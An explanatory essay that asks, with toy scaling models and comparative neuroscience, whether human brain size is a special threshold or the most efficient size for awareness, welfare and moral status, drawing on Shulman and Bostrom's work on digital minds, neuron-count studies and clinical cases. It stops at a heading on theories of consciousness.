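# Is human brain size a special threshold for awareness and moral status?

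## What does it mean to ask whether human brain size is special?

Minds differ in size, in the sense that some use far more brain tissue or computation than others. An insect's mind is tiny beside a human's, and an artificial mind might some day do more computing than all living humans combined. Asking whether human brain size is special means asking how a mind's awareness, welfare or moral status changes with its size, and whether that relationship changes near the size of an ordinary adult human brain. If it does, minds of about our size could turn out to be the best relative to the brain tissue or computation they use.

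The question in this form comes from Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), later printed as a chapter of *Rethinking Moral Status* (2021). Shulman and Bostrom, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, were writing about what humans would owe to conscious machines. They discuss size in a short section headed "Mind scale", as the last of nine ways in which a digital mind might get more welfare from the same resources than a human can. They picture minds ranging from the insect-like, or even the thermostat-like, to vast superintelligences. Minds further up the range take more resources to build and also matter more morally, and Shulman and Bostrom ask whether the resources or the moral importance increases faster.

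If welfare grows more slowly than the resources a mind requires, a mind that requires twice the resources has less than twice the welfare, and building enormous numbers of tiny minds produces the greatest total. In that case, the insects alive today may already far exceed humanity in their combined capacity for welfare. If welfare grows faster than resources, the greatest total comes from putting everything into a few giant minds. Human-sized minds would produce the most welfare only if the relation between size and value changed at about our own level, which Shulman and Bostrom regard as a very special case.

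They are tentative about how unlikely this is. Judged impartially, they write, a best size so close to our own seems "somewhat unlikely", but they allow that it would be less surprising to someone who ties well-being to human experience or human nature. About awareness, they say only that it is not obvious why human size should be the most efficient, and that one would have to look at particular theories of consciousness. They find the idea that human size is best for moral status "a little suspicious" without further justification. By the end of the section, they call a peak at human size unlikely, without the "somewhat". They offer no model or data for any of this, only a few paragraphs of argument about where the burden of proof lies, and much depends on what exactly one takes to be growing.

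### Awareness, welfare, status and weight

Awareness here means conscious experience. A creature has it if there is something it is like to be that creature. Welfare, or well-being, is how well or badly a life goes for the one who lives it. Awareness and welfare usually go together, but philosophers use the example of Vulcans to show how a creature might have the first without the second. Vulcans, named after the unemotional aliens of *Star Trek*, are imaginary beings who are conscious but feel no pleasure, pain or emotion. A Vulcan and a human could be equally aware of a sunset, but only the human would enjoy it. If welfare consists of pleasure and pain, the Vulcan has no welfare.

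Philosophers disagree about whether the Vulcan would matter morally. In *Affective Consciousness and Moral Status*, Smithies argues that it would not, because moral status requires some capacity for feeling. He is responding to David Chalmers, who grants moral status to every conscious being. *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies* (2024) also finds that the Vulcan case supports the more inclusive view. Because of this dispute, a finding about how awareness grows with brain size need not apply to welfare or moral status.

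Capacity for welfare is the range between the worst and the best that a being's life can contain. *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species*, a report from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, gives the example of a pig that will spend her whole life in a gestation crate. Her life there can only go badly, but she has the same capacity for welfare as a pig with room to roam, which is why her confinement is a tragedy. The report restricts "can" to the normal variation within a species. Otherwise, a pig's capacity could include the godlike pleasures she might have with an artificially altered brain, and we would learn nothing about real pigs. This restriction suits a charity deciding which farm animals to help. It is less suitable for deciding which minds to build, because the design is still open and we have to consider each design's range separately.

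A creature with a narrow range of welfare at any one moment can still have more welfare over its life than one with a wide range, if it lives long enough. Comparisons between minds of different sizes are therefore clearer if lifespan is held fixed.

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. We have a reason to spare an animal pain for the animal's sake, regardless of the effects on anyone else, but no such reason to protect a coffee mug from damage. Philosophers disagree about whether moral status comes in degrees. Peter Singer thinks it does not, and that pains of equal intensity and duration are equally bad in a mouse and a human. Shelly Kagan thinks it does, and that the same amount of welfare is therefore more valuable in a being with higher status.

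A difference in welfare is easily mistaken for a difference in moral status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* describes a human and a rabbit who are both in danger of death. We may have a much stronger reason to save the human simply because a human loses more by dying, even if the two have exactly the same status. Kagan's view also allows status to differ when the welfare at stake is the same. A dog and a person could suffer the same pain, and the person's pain would count for more.

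Moral weight, the broadest of these terms, is how much a being's interests count compared with those of others, whatever the reason. Fischer, in *New Open Access Book*, describes it roughly as the adjustment that makes the estimated benefits of helping an animal and helping a human comparable. He adds that differences in capacity for welfare amount to moral weights only on certain controversial assumptions. An obvious one is that the beings compared have equal moral status.

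The Rethink Priorities report combines welfare and moral status by multiplying an amount of welfare by a number between 0 and 1 that stands for status. A pain of ten units counts as ten in a being with a status of 1 and as five in a being with a status of 0.5, even though both beings feel the same pain. The highest possible status is 1, but the formula does not imply that humans have it.

Shulman and Bostrom call a being a *super-beneficiary* if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into its own well-being, and a *super-patient* if it has a higher moral status than a human. They prefer these terms to "utility monster", which they find pejorative. Robert Nozick used that term for a creature that gains far more from every sacrifice than others lose by it.

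*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), a later survey of 67 experts, applies "super-beneficiary" to any digital mind with more than a thousand times a human's capacity for welfare, regardless of the resources it uses. A giant mind with two thousand times our capacity that used five thousand times the resources we do would meet this definition but not Shulman and Bostrom's.

The original paper is also somewhat loose about what counts as a super-beneficiary. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary as an individual, but then count the ease of copying digital minds among the reasons to expect super-beneficiaries. A large population can outweigh humanity even if no single member does. The objection seems right, and it matters here because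 the case for tiny minds rests wholly on how many of them there are.

### What makes a life go well, and for whom

Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sets out.

- Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured both mainly by how intense they are and how long they last.
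- Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires come true. Someone who wants to write a great novel does not get what they want from a machine that gives them the perfect illusion of having written one.
- Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for a person, and that their value does not reduce to pleasure or to getting what one wants.

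The choice between these theories could change which size of mind looks best. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a mind whose only preference is that at least fourteen stars exist. On a simple desire theory, that mind is doing very well, and it need not be large. Many desire theorists would refuse to count such an odd preference, and on their view doing well would take a larger mind. Some list theorists understand achievement as carrying out plans with many layers of sub-plans, which presumably takes a fairly large mind.

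The question's other piece of moral theory is the impartial view, which gives no extra weight to a being for belonging to one's own group or species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) quotes Henry Sidgwick's classic statement that the good of one individual matters no more than the good of any other "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe". The entry also reports Bernard Gert's point that nobody is impartial in general, only towards a particular group and in a particular respect. Here the group is every being that has welfare, and the respect is how much a given amount of welfare counts. An impartial view can treat a human and a bee differently because the human may have more at stake, but not because the human is human. Any advantage of human-sized minds would therefore have to come from facts about minds.

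### Threshold, kink, plateau and peak

A *threshold* is a level below which something is absent and above which it is present. For example, water in an open pan at sea level boils at 100 degrees Celsius but not at 95. Someone who thinks that brains under a certain size have no awareness at all believes in a threshold of this kind.

A *kink* is a point where only the growth rate of something already present changes sharply. In many countries, for example, a person whose salary crosses into a higher tax band was already paying income tax, and now pays more on each additional pound. A *plateau* is a range over which more input adds nothing, as when a driver presses the pedal harder in a lorry that has already reached the top speed its limiter allows.

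A *peak* is the size at which value per unit of resource is highest. Most cars go farthest on a litre of petrol at a moderate speed, and less far when driven much slower or faster. Similarly, the most efficient size of mind need not be the one with the most total value. Thresholds, kinks and plateaus describe how value grows with size, but the location of the peak also depends on the resources each size requires.

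Writers on moral status often use "threshold" to cover two of these shapes at once, a threshold and the plateau after it. On the "threshold conception" described in the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on moral status, for example, all beings with the relevant capacity have the same status, however well or badly they exercise it. The threshold and the plateau need separate arguments, because a property could appear suddenly at some level of ability and then keep rising. The position of the threshold also needs an argument. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* observes that the properties philosophers usually cite, such as sentience or sophisticated thought, come in degrees, so a theory has to justify how much of the property is enough.

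### Three claims about humans

People who say that the human mind is special may have any of these in mind:

1. Humans have more awareness, or a higher moral status, than any other known animal.
2. Nothing could have more awareness, or a higher moral status, than a human has.
3. Human-sized minds give the most awareness, welfare or status per unit of resource.

Most people agree that adult humans have the highest moral status, but "highest" can mean the highest we have met or the highest possible, and people tend to blur the two in ordinary talk. Philosophers' term "full moral status" has the same ambiguity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the grounds of moral status says that there is no higher status, while its *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* uses the word "full" but explicitly takes no position on whether something could have a higher one. A survey of existing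 animals can't settle whether a higher status is possible, because none of them has a mind much more capable than ours.

Even if no possible mind had more awareness than a human, the human brain might not be the most efficient size, meaning the size that yields the most awareness for the resources used. Suppose a brain a thousandth the size of ours uses a thousandth of the resources and has a hundredth of the awareness. The resources that run one human brain could then run a thousand small ones, with ten times the awareness in total. A ceiling at the human level would rule out only larger minds as a better use of resources, since they would use more and have no more awareness. Human brains could also be the most efficient size without being at a ceiling. A mind ten times our size might use ten times the resources and have five times our awareness, which is more than any human has but less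 per unit of resources.

All these sums assume that amounts in separate minds add up, which some philosophers doubt. The entry on well-being describes a soul who must choose between eighty years of a rich human life and the life of a barely sentient oyster, which can last as long as one likes. If only the amount of pleasure counts, a long enough oyster life is the better choice, which many people reject. The same doubt arises when the small pleasures belong to many creatures. Jean Kazez, quoted in the Rethink Priorities report, denies that any number of squirrel lives adds up to what is valuable in one chimpanzee life. If Kazez is right, tiny minds could be worth less in total than larger ones, however few resources each tiny mind needs.

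## What pattern would make human-sized minds the best use of resources?

Let s be the size of a mind measured in human brains, so an ordinary adult has s = 1. Let V(s) be the value of a mind of that size, which could mean its awareness, its welfare or its moral weight. Let C(s) be the resources needed to build it and run it for a fixed period. A budget of resources B then supports B/C(s) minds. If the values of separate minds can be added, their total value is B × V(s)/C(s), so the best size is the one with the highest V(s)/C(s).

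For human-sized minds (s = 1) to be the best use of resources, value per unit of cost (V/C) must rise up to that size and fall after it. This means that a 1 per cent increase in cost must raise the value of a slightly smaller mind by more than 1 per cent and that of a slightly larger mind by less than 1 per cent.

If the resources a mind needs are proportional to its size, human-sized minds are the best use of resources only if one is worth more than two half-sized minds, and two are worth more than one mind of double the size. Some people would doubt the second condition. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Why might one value animals far less than humans?* imagines a billion humans gradually joining their minds together, and guesses that the joined mind would have at least the same order of consciousness and moral weight as the billion separate ones. If that is right,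 human-sized minds could be at best a slightly better use of resources than giant ones.

### Power laws and the knife-edge at a = 1

In the simplest model, the resources a mind uses are proportional to its size, C = s, and its value follows a power law, V = s^a. Doubling a mind's size then multiplies its value by 2^a. Value per unit of resources is s^a/s, or s^(a−1).

If a = 0.5, value is the square root of size. A mind one ten-thousandth of human size then has a hundredth of a human's value but uses a ten-thousandth of the resources, so it gives 100 times the value per unit of resource (V/C). If a = 1.5, a mind ten thousand times human size has a million times the value and uses ten thousand times the resources, so it also gives 100 times the value per unit. If a = 1, value is proportional to resource use, so all sizes give the same value per unit. The table shows V/C for these exponents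 and for two very close to 1.

| Exponent a | 1/10,000 of human size | Human size | 10,000 times human size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.95 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.05 | 0.63 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |

No exponent makes human-sized minds the single best use of resources, and neither do the other simple growth laws that people have suggested. The essay *On Moral Scaling Laws* considers moral worth that stays constant with the size of a mind, or that grows linearly, as a power law or exponentially. It shows that someone could reasonably argue for each, without endorsing any of them. If worth is constant, the smallest mind that has any worth is the best use of resources. If worth grows exponentially, the largest mind is best, by a far wider margin than under a power law.

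At a = 1, minds of all sizes tie, so human-sized minds have no advantage, and even a small change in a breaks the tie. An ant needs very roughly a ten-millionth of the resources that a human needs, so ants and humans tie only if one human is worth ten million ants. If a human is worth one million ants, the same resources produce ten times as much value in ants as in humans, and if a human is worth a hundred million, they produce ten times as much in humans. If size is measured by resources, a must be between about 0.96 and 1.04 for ants and humans to produce value within a factor of two of each other from the same resources.

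The same point holds over a shorter range, from mice to humans. *Totalism, Animals and the Repugnant Conclusion* observes that the same resources could support a much larger population of small animals than of humans. A person eats around 1.8 kilograms of food a day and a mouse around 3 grams. Counting food alone, humans are the better use of resources only if a human's welfare at a given moment is more than 600 times a mouse's.

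A value close to a = 1 is plausible when a digital mind uses more computation to run faster rather than to become more complex. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the well-being a longer life brings should be measured by subjective time, or time as the mind experiences it. They also cite an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that doubling a mind's speed would require close to double the hardware, up to speeds well beyond ours. A mind that lives through a thousand years in one calendar year would then have about a thousand times the welfare and need about a thousand times the hardware. Only near the limits of the technology would the hardware needed start to grow faster than the welfare. If mind size means operations per second, there could be a long stretch above human size over which faster minds produce about as much welfare per unit of hardware as ours.

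### Thresholds, kinks and S-curves

Middle-sized minds can be the best use of resources if the relation between size and value changes somewhere along the range. Suppose value reaches a threshold at some size t and then stops rising, as on the view that moral status doesn't increase once a being is a person. Extra size beyond t then uses more resources without adding value, so the best mind is the smallest one that passes the threshold, and human size is best only if humans barely pass it. If t is a tenth of human size, the resources for one human-sized mind could support ten minds at the threshold, each worth as much as a human.

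The plateau in this model does not have to be flat. The smallest mind above the threshold t is still the best use of resources as long as value above t grows more slowly than the resources a mind needs. If value grows faster, the threshold still rules out tiny minds, but a giant mind is the best use of resources.

A kink at human size makes human-sized minds the best use of resources only if the exponent falls there from above 1 to below 1. Suppose it is 1.5 up to human size and 0.5 beyond it. V/C then peaks at s = 1, and minds a hundred times smaller or larger give only a tenth as much value per unit of resources. If the exponent instead halves from 0.8 to 0.4, tiny minds are still the best use, because value was already growing more slowly than resource use below human size. If it rises from 0.5 to 1.5, human size becomes the worst size.

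An S-curve makes the same change gradually. Value starts low, climbs steeply and then levels off towards a maximum. One such curve is V = s^3/(k^3 + s^3), where the maximum is 1 and k is the size at which a mind has half of it. With C = s, value per unit of cost is

V/C = s^2/(k^3 + s^3).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 2(k^3 + s^3) = 3s^3, so s^3 = 2k^3 and the peak is at s ≈ 1.26k. The peak is at human size only if k is about 0.79. With k = 0.1, the best mind is about an eighth of human size, and a human-sized mind gives less than a fifth of the best value per unit. With k = 10, the best mind is more than twelve times human size, and a human-sized mind gives about 2 per cent of the best value per unit.

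There is some room for error because the top of the curve is fairly flat. Human-sized minds come within 10 per cent of the best value per unit for any k between about 0.56 and 1.09. That range spans a factor of about two, whereas possible mind sizes span many factors of ten. The S-curve guarantees that some middle size is best, but that size depends on k, and the curve's shape doesn't tie k to the human brain.

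### A peak that comes from costs alone

So far, the resources a mind uses have been proportional to its size. Real minds also have overheads that hardly depend on size. An animal needs a body to find food and keep warm, and a digital mind might need a power supply, a cooling system and someone to maintain them. Let f be this fixed overhead, in units of the resources needed to run one human brain's worth of mind, so that the total is C = f + s.

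With a still at 0.5, the case in which tiny minds did best, V/C is now s^0.5/(f + s). Increasing s raises this ratio as long as it raises value by a larger proportion than cost. The two proportions are equal when 0.5/s = 1/(f + s), which gives s = f, so the best size is the one at which the mind itself costs as much as its overheads. With smaller minds, too much of the money goes on overheads, and value grows too slowly to justify larger ones.

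If f = 1, human-sized minds give the most value per unit of resources, and minds a hundred times smaller or larger give about a fifth as much. If engineers then cut the overheads to a hundredth, the best size also falls to a hundredth of ours, and human-sized minds give only about a fifth of the best value per unit. The peak moves because the technology changed, while everyone's awareness and moral status stayed the same. Evidence that human-sized minds were the most economical to build would therefore not show that human size is special for awareness, welfare or moral status.

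When value is exactly proportional to size (a = 1), the fixed resources f that each mind needs also break the tie between sizes, in favour of larger minds. V/C is then s/(f + s), which keeps rising as minds grow, but by less and less. A mind a hundred times as large as f already achieves 99 per cent of the maximum.

### Vast numbers of insects, or a few giants

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, use rough numbers to show how insects might already outweigh humanity morally. They assume that the moral concern we owe a being is proportional to its capacity for feelings such as pain and pleasure. They also suppose that many insects have at least a millionth of a human's capacity, and put the number of insects at about 10^19. Insects would then have the total capacity of about 10^13 humans, more than a thousand times that of the roughly eight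 billion humans alive.

That number of insects is probably too high. Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, combined measurements from around 500 sites and also arrived at about 10^19, but for all soil arthropods. About 95 per cent of those are mites and springtails, which most biologists do not class as insects. The remaining 5 per cent, at a millionth of a human's capacity each, would still have about sixty times humanity's total capacity. The weak point is that the millionth is assumed, not measured. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong call it "not unreasonable", and take no position on whether to accept the conclusion or reject the premises.

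Insects could have a large total welfare without being efficient, since they might also use far more resources than we do. Biomass gives limited evidence that they don't. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate the dry mass of all land arthropods at about 300 million tonnes, similar to that of humanity and its livestock. So if insects have many times our total welfare, they probably don't use many times more living matter.

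Sebo (2023), in *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, argues that classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total of pleasure minus pain, must prefer bringing about a population of ants to one of humans if the ants' total would be greater, other things being equal. The title plays on Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of people with excellent lives. Sebo accepts the conclusion about ants in theory. In practice, he thinks there are reasons to keep giving humans priority for now, because we know little about how to help insects and because what happens to humanity will probably determine how many beings can exist in future and how well they can live. In a passage that Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong quote, he expects that in the long run the best population will be either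 many more beings much smaller than us or far fewer beings much larger than us. A power law with an exponent below 1 gives the first outcome, and an exponent above 1 gives the second.

At the large end of the size range, *On Moral Scaling Laws* suggests that the best long-term use of resources would probably be to turn nearly all the matter we can reach into one enormous mind and keep it in a slightly pleasant state for a while. This would be better than building many galaxy-sized brains, even if those could be much happier.

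Both extremes depend on adding up value across separate minds, and one way to avoid favoring insects is to refuse to add up very small benefits. Most people would save one human life rather than cure any number of mild headaches. Perhaps a benefit to one individual always outweighs benefits to others that are tiny in comparison, however many others there are. Lohmar (2025), in *The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species*, rejects this principle by imagining a species with so much more capacity for welfare than ours that our greatest benefits are tiny beside theirs. Suppose we can either give one member of this species a benefit a million times larger than the largest possible human benefit, or use the same resources to give a billion humans that largest human benefit. Helping the humans does a thousand times more good in total, yet the principle implies that we should help the one giant.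 Lohmar finds that clearly wrong. The principle also wouldn't make human-sized minds the best use of resources, because it would give sufficiently larger minds the same absolute priority over humans that it gives humans over insects.

### What experts expected of very large capacities

In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad asked 67 people whether digital minds with a far greater capacity for welfare than humans would matter much in practice. The participants were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 4 people who claimed no specific expertise, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. Caviola and Saad found them largely through research groups and professional networks, and warn that the sample probably has too many people who think digital minds are plausible or important.

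The participants were asked to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to estimate how much of digital minds' total welfare, ten years later, would come from minds with more than 1,000 times the welfare capacity of a typical human. The most common answer was 0 per cent and the median was 7.5 per cent, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 23.1 per cent.

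Such minds could be rare and still account for 7.5 per cent of the total. If all other digital minds had human capacity, and every mind's welfare were proportional to its capacity, it would be enough for about one mind in twelve thousand to have 1,000 times human capacity. One in a thousand would account for half of the total. Some participants made the related point that these minds would contribute either almost nothing or almost everything.

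The low median is only weak evidence about how value grows with size. Some participants doubted that welfare keeps pace with computing power, and some doubted that "1,000 times human capacity" means anything definite. But others gave reasons unrelated to efficiency, such as that ten years might be too short to build such minds, or that companies might earn more from many small systems. A mind could also reach 1,000 times human capacity through speed alone. The survey provides no evidence about tiny minds, because Caviola and Saad told participants to consider only digital minds with at least roughly human capacity for welfare.

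## How does the human brain compare in size, and how much of it matters for awareness?

Where the human brain ranks in size depends on the measure. It has about a third of the mass of an African elephant's brain and about a third as many neurons, the cells that carry the brain's signals. But it has about three times as many neurons in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that neuroscientists associate with perception, memory and planning.

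| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in whole brain | Neurons in cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Long-finned pilot whale | 3.1–4.6 kg | no count | 37 billion or about 3 billion (disputed) |
| Minke whale | 2.7 kg | 57 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Human | 1.5 kg | 86 billion (disputed) | 16 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 0.45 kg | 28 billion (predicted) | 6–7 billion |
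| Azure-winged magpie (crow family) | a few grams | 700 million | no layered cortex |
| Mouse | about 0.5 g | about 70 million | about 14 million |
| Honeybee | about 0.001 g | about 1 million | no cortex |

Most of the large counts come from one method, in which researchers grind brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei, stain the neurons' nuclei, and count small samples under a microscope. Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues (2009), in *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells make the human brain*, used it and found an average of 86 billion neurons in four men's brains, with 19 per cent of them in the cortex. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found 257 billion in a single elephant. Of these, 97.5 per cent were in the cerebellum, a dense structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. The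 magpie's figure comes from Fabiano, in *Vertebrate neuron counts*, and those for the mouse and the honeybee are commonly quoted round numbers.

The well-known estimate of 86 billion neurons is uncertain because it comes from only four brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculates that with so small a sample, the true average for men could plausibly be from 73 to 99 billion. The only other study he found used the same method on five elderly women, and implies an average between 61 and 73 billion. He has no clear explanation for the difference. But even 61 billion is about twice the predicted total for a chimpanzee and a quarter of the elephant's, so the uncertainty doesn't change the order in the table.

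The dispute about whales could change it. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues, 2014) estimates that pilot whales have an average of 37 billion cortical neurons, over twice the human figure in the table. This estimate was scaled up from about 200 neurons counted in thin sections of cortex from each of ten whales. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, think counts of this kind are far too high. They applied the nuclei method to half the brain of one minke whale and estimated 3.2 billion cortical neurons for the whole brain, whereas an earlier study of thin sections had given 12.8 billion. Their lower figure is close to what the scaling rule for the whale's hoofed relatives predicts, and the same rule predicts only about 3 billion for a pilot whale.

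Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues blame sparse sampling for the earlier high counts. They calculate that the average counting frame in the earlier minke study contained less than one neuron. But sparse sampling should make counts erratic rather than uniformly high, and all ten pilot whales had between 29 and 46 billion neurons. Humans probably do have the most cortical neurons of any animal, but confirming this would require counting a pilot whale's neurons with the newer method.

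### A scaled-up primate brain

In her chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel reviews the measures by which people have thought the human brain exceptional. Humans do not rank first in brain mass, cortical mass, cortical folding, or brain mass as a share of body mass. The cortex makes up about 76 per cent of brain mass in humans, slightly more than in horses (74.5 per cent) or chimpanzees (73 per cent).

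Humans have by far the highest encephalization quotient, which is an animal's brain mass divided by the mass expected for its body size. Ours is around 7 or 8, and an African elephant's is 1.3. But the quotient is a poor guide to ability. Capuchin monkeys have a higher quotient than gorillas, yet gorillas do better on cognitive tests.

Herculano-Houzel attributes human cognitive ability to our very large number of neurons, which we have because we are primates with an unusually large brain. In rodents, neurons get bigger as the brain gains more of them, so a brain with ten times the neurons has 35 times the mass. In primates, neurons stay about the same size, so ten times the neurons takes only ten or eleven times the mass. A rodent brain of 1.5 kilograms would have about 12 billion neurons, a seventh of the human number.

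The human brain has roughly as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its mass, and they are divided between the cortex and cerebellum in the usual primate proportions. Our cortex may even have fewer neurons than expected. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues use an equation that predicts 24.5 billion cortical neurons for a primate brain as heavy as ours, but the actual count is about 16 billion.

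The trend in cell counts therefore doesn't change at human brain size. If awareness grows differently above and below our level, the reason must be how neurons connect or what a given number of them can do. The arrangement of the cortex does differ between species. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* cites measurements of the prefrontal cortex, an area important for planning. In those measurements, it takes up nearly 30 per cent of the neocortex (which is most of the cortex) in humans and 17 per cent in chimpanzees.

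Neurons also differ between species. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues report that cortical neurons in minke whales branch less than those in giraffes, and may spend much of their energy producing heat. Among animals with very small brains, Rethink Priorities points to bees, which can recognise by one sense an object they have met through another, and which appear to play. Scientists once thought these abilities needed a large brain, but evidently they don't.

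### Why brains are not larger

The main drawback of a larger brain is that it uses more energy. Herculano-Houzel finds that a neuron uses about the same amount on average in mice, rats, squirrels, monkeys, baboons and humans, roughly 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons. A human brain with 86 billion neurons therefore needs about 516 kilocalories a day. That is a fifth to a quarter of the body's energy use, though the brain is only about 2 per cent of the body's mass. So energy use is proportional to brain size, as in the simplest model above, if size is measured by the number of neurons. It isn't proportional to brain mass, because larger rodent brains have more mass per neuron.

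Herculano-Houzel estimates that the human brain has 60 billion more neurons than an ancestor's orangutan-sized brain. The extra neurons need 360 kilocalories a day, which she thinks great apes probably couldn't get from their diet. She suggests that cooking lifted this limit for our ancestors, because cooked food yields more energy and takes less time to eat. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* disputes this. The model behind the energy limit uses feeding rates from living primates that eat mostly plants and fruit, and doesn't account for early humans eating more meat and fat.

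The other drawback is delay. Signals leave a neuron along a fibre called an axon, and they travel faster along thicker axons. Herculano-Houzel infers that in primates with more cortical neurons, the axons between distant parts of the cortex are longer but hardly any thicker. Their average length grows as the number of neurons to the power 0.242, so a cortex with ten times the neurons would have long-range axons about 75 per cent longer, and signals would presumably take that much longer to arrive. The number of neurons with such axons would grow only about sevenfold (the exponent is 0.841), so larger brains rely more on local connections.

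These demands may explain why our brains stopped growing, but they are not evidence that awareness per unit of resources peaks at human size. Natural selection favours brains that help their owners leave descendants. An animal with a larger brain could leave fewer descendants because it couldn't find enough food, even if each extra calorie would have produced more awareness than the last. The limit on brain size also changes with circumstances, as does a peak that comes from overheads. If Herculano-Houzel is right about cooking, the limit rose when our ancestors learned to control fire.

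Shulman and Bostrom note that signals can travel faster in computer hardware than in human nerves, so a machine could be physically much larger than a brain before its signals were delayed as much. These delays would limit awareness itself only if it required distant parts of a mind to interact within some fixed time.

### People with much of the brain missing

A few people are born without a cerebellum. By the usual estimate, the human brain has 86 billion neurons, and about 69 billion of them, or 80 per cent, are in the cerebellum. Someone born without one would have about 17 billion neurons, fewer than the predicted total for a chimpanzee. People with this condition usually learn to walk and talk late, move clumsily and slur their speech, and many have some intellectual disability. But they can talk about what they see and feel, and there is little reason to doubt that they are aware.

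This makes the total number of neurons seem like the wrong measure of size for questions about awareness. Elephants have more neurons than humans only because they have more in the cerebellum. The cerebellum may still contribute to awareness in people who have one, since other regions may take over part of its work in a brain that develops without it. And although we can tell from a conversation that someone is aware, we can't measure how aware they are.

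Other people live with one cerebral hemisphere because surgeons removed or disconnected the other, usually in childhood, to stop severe epilepsy. A person who loses a whole hemisphere loses about half the cortex, including some 8 billion neurons. That is only a tenth of the brain's neurons but around 40 per cent of its mass. Many of these patients walk, talk and go to school, though they typically have weakness on one side of the body and lose half their field of vision.

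Such people make it hard to believe that awareness has a threshold somewhere between half a human cortex and a whole one. The cases are much weaker evidence about how awareness grows with the amount of cortex. Disease had often already damaged the missing hemisphere, so it may have been contributing little before the operation, and a child's remaining hemisphere can take over some of its functions. Someone whose awareness had halved might also be unable to notice. If awareness were proportional to the number of cortical neurons, a person with one hemisphere would have about half the usual amount, and nothing in these patients' behaviour rules that out.

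### Structure as well as size

Shulman and Bostrom argue that even if the human brain's size were the best for producing awareness or moral status, its structure might not be. Much of the cortex processes detailed visual information, yet people with blurred vision or total blindness appear to be capable of just as much awareness as people with excellent eyesight, and to have the same moral status. Someone designing a mind could presumably leave that tissue out or use it for something that matters more.

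The example is weaker than it appears, because the visual cortex of people blind from birth still responds to touch, sound and language, for instance when they read Braille. Their awareness may therefore draw on as much cortex as anyone else's. The example shows that awareness doesn't depend on detailed vision, but it doesn't show how much brain tissue awareness needs. People born without a cerebellum support Shulman and Bostrom's argument better, because they are missing the tissue itself.

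If the cerebellum adds nothing to awareness, a mind could have all of a human's awareness with a fifth of the neurons, and so five times as much awareness per neuron. Human size might still be best among brains with our proportion of neurons in the cerebellum, but that wouldn't tell us the best size for a mind if a designer could change the proportion. A design with fewer neurons that add nothing to awareness might do best when it is small, or when it has 86 billion neurons that all contribute.

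### Differences among healthy adults

If awareness depended steeply on brain size near human scale, ordinary adults should differ greatly in how aware they are. The five women whose data Goriely examined had no cognitive impairment and had brains weighing between 1,014 and 1,403 grams. The four men studied by Azevedo and colleagues had brains averaging 1,509 grams, with a standard deviation of 299 grams, so at least one must have weighed more than 1,650 grams. Among these nine people, the heaviest brain was therefore over 1.6 times as heavy as the lightest.

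Neuron counts don't follow brain mass closely at this scale. The lightest of the women's brains had 72 billion neurons and the heaviest had 63 billion. Counts differ more between people in the cortex. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies of adults, and in each the highest cortical count is at least twice the lowest. In one, counts ranged from 7.2 to 14.4 billion, so the lowest was close to the chimpanzee's 6 to 7 billion.

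If awareness required a brain of at least, say, 1,200 grams, the woman with the lightest brain would have had none, which nobody would believe. A very steep power law is almost as implausible. If awareness grew as the tenth power of brain mass, the person with the heaviest of the nine brains would have had more than a hundred times the awareness of the person with the lightest, and a difference that large would surely show in what people do and report.

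A less steep rise in awareness with brain size is harder to rule out. With an exponent of 1.5, the heaviest brain would have had only about twice the awareness of the lightest, and it isn't clear that anyone would notice the difference. Even effects on cognitive ability, which is much easier to test, are hard to find within a species. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* reports that evidence from guppies bred for larger brains supports the idea that more neurons improve cognition, but evidence from laboratory mice does not. It also reports that the link in humans is moderate and differs between the sexes.

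A peak at human size would require the exponent to fall from above 1 to below 1 there. Comparing healthy adults can't show whether it does, because their brains differ too little in size and awareness is too hard to measure.

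## Do theories of consciousness put a threshold near the human level?

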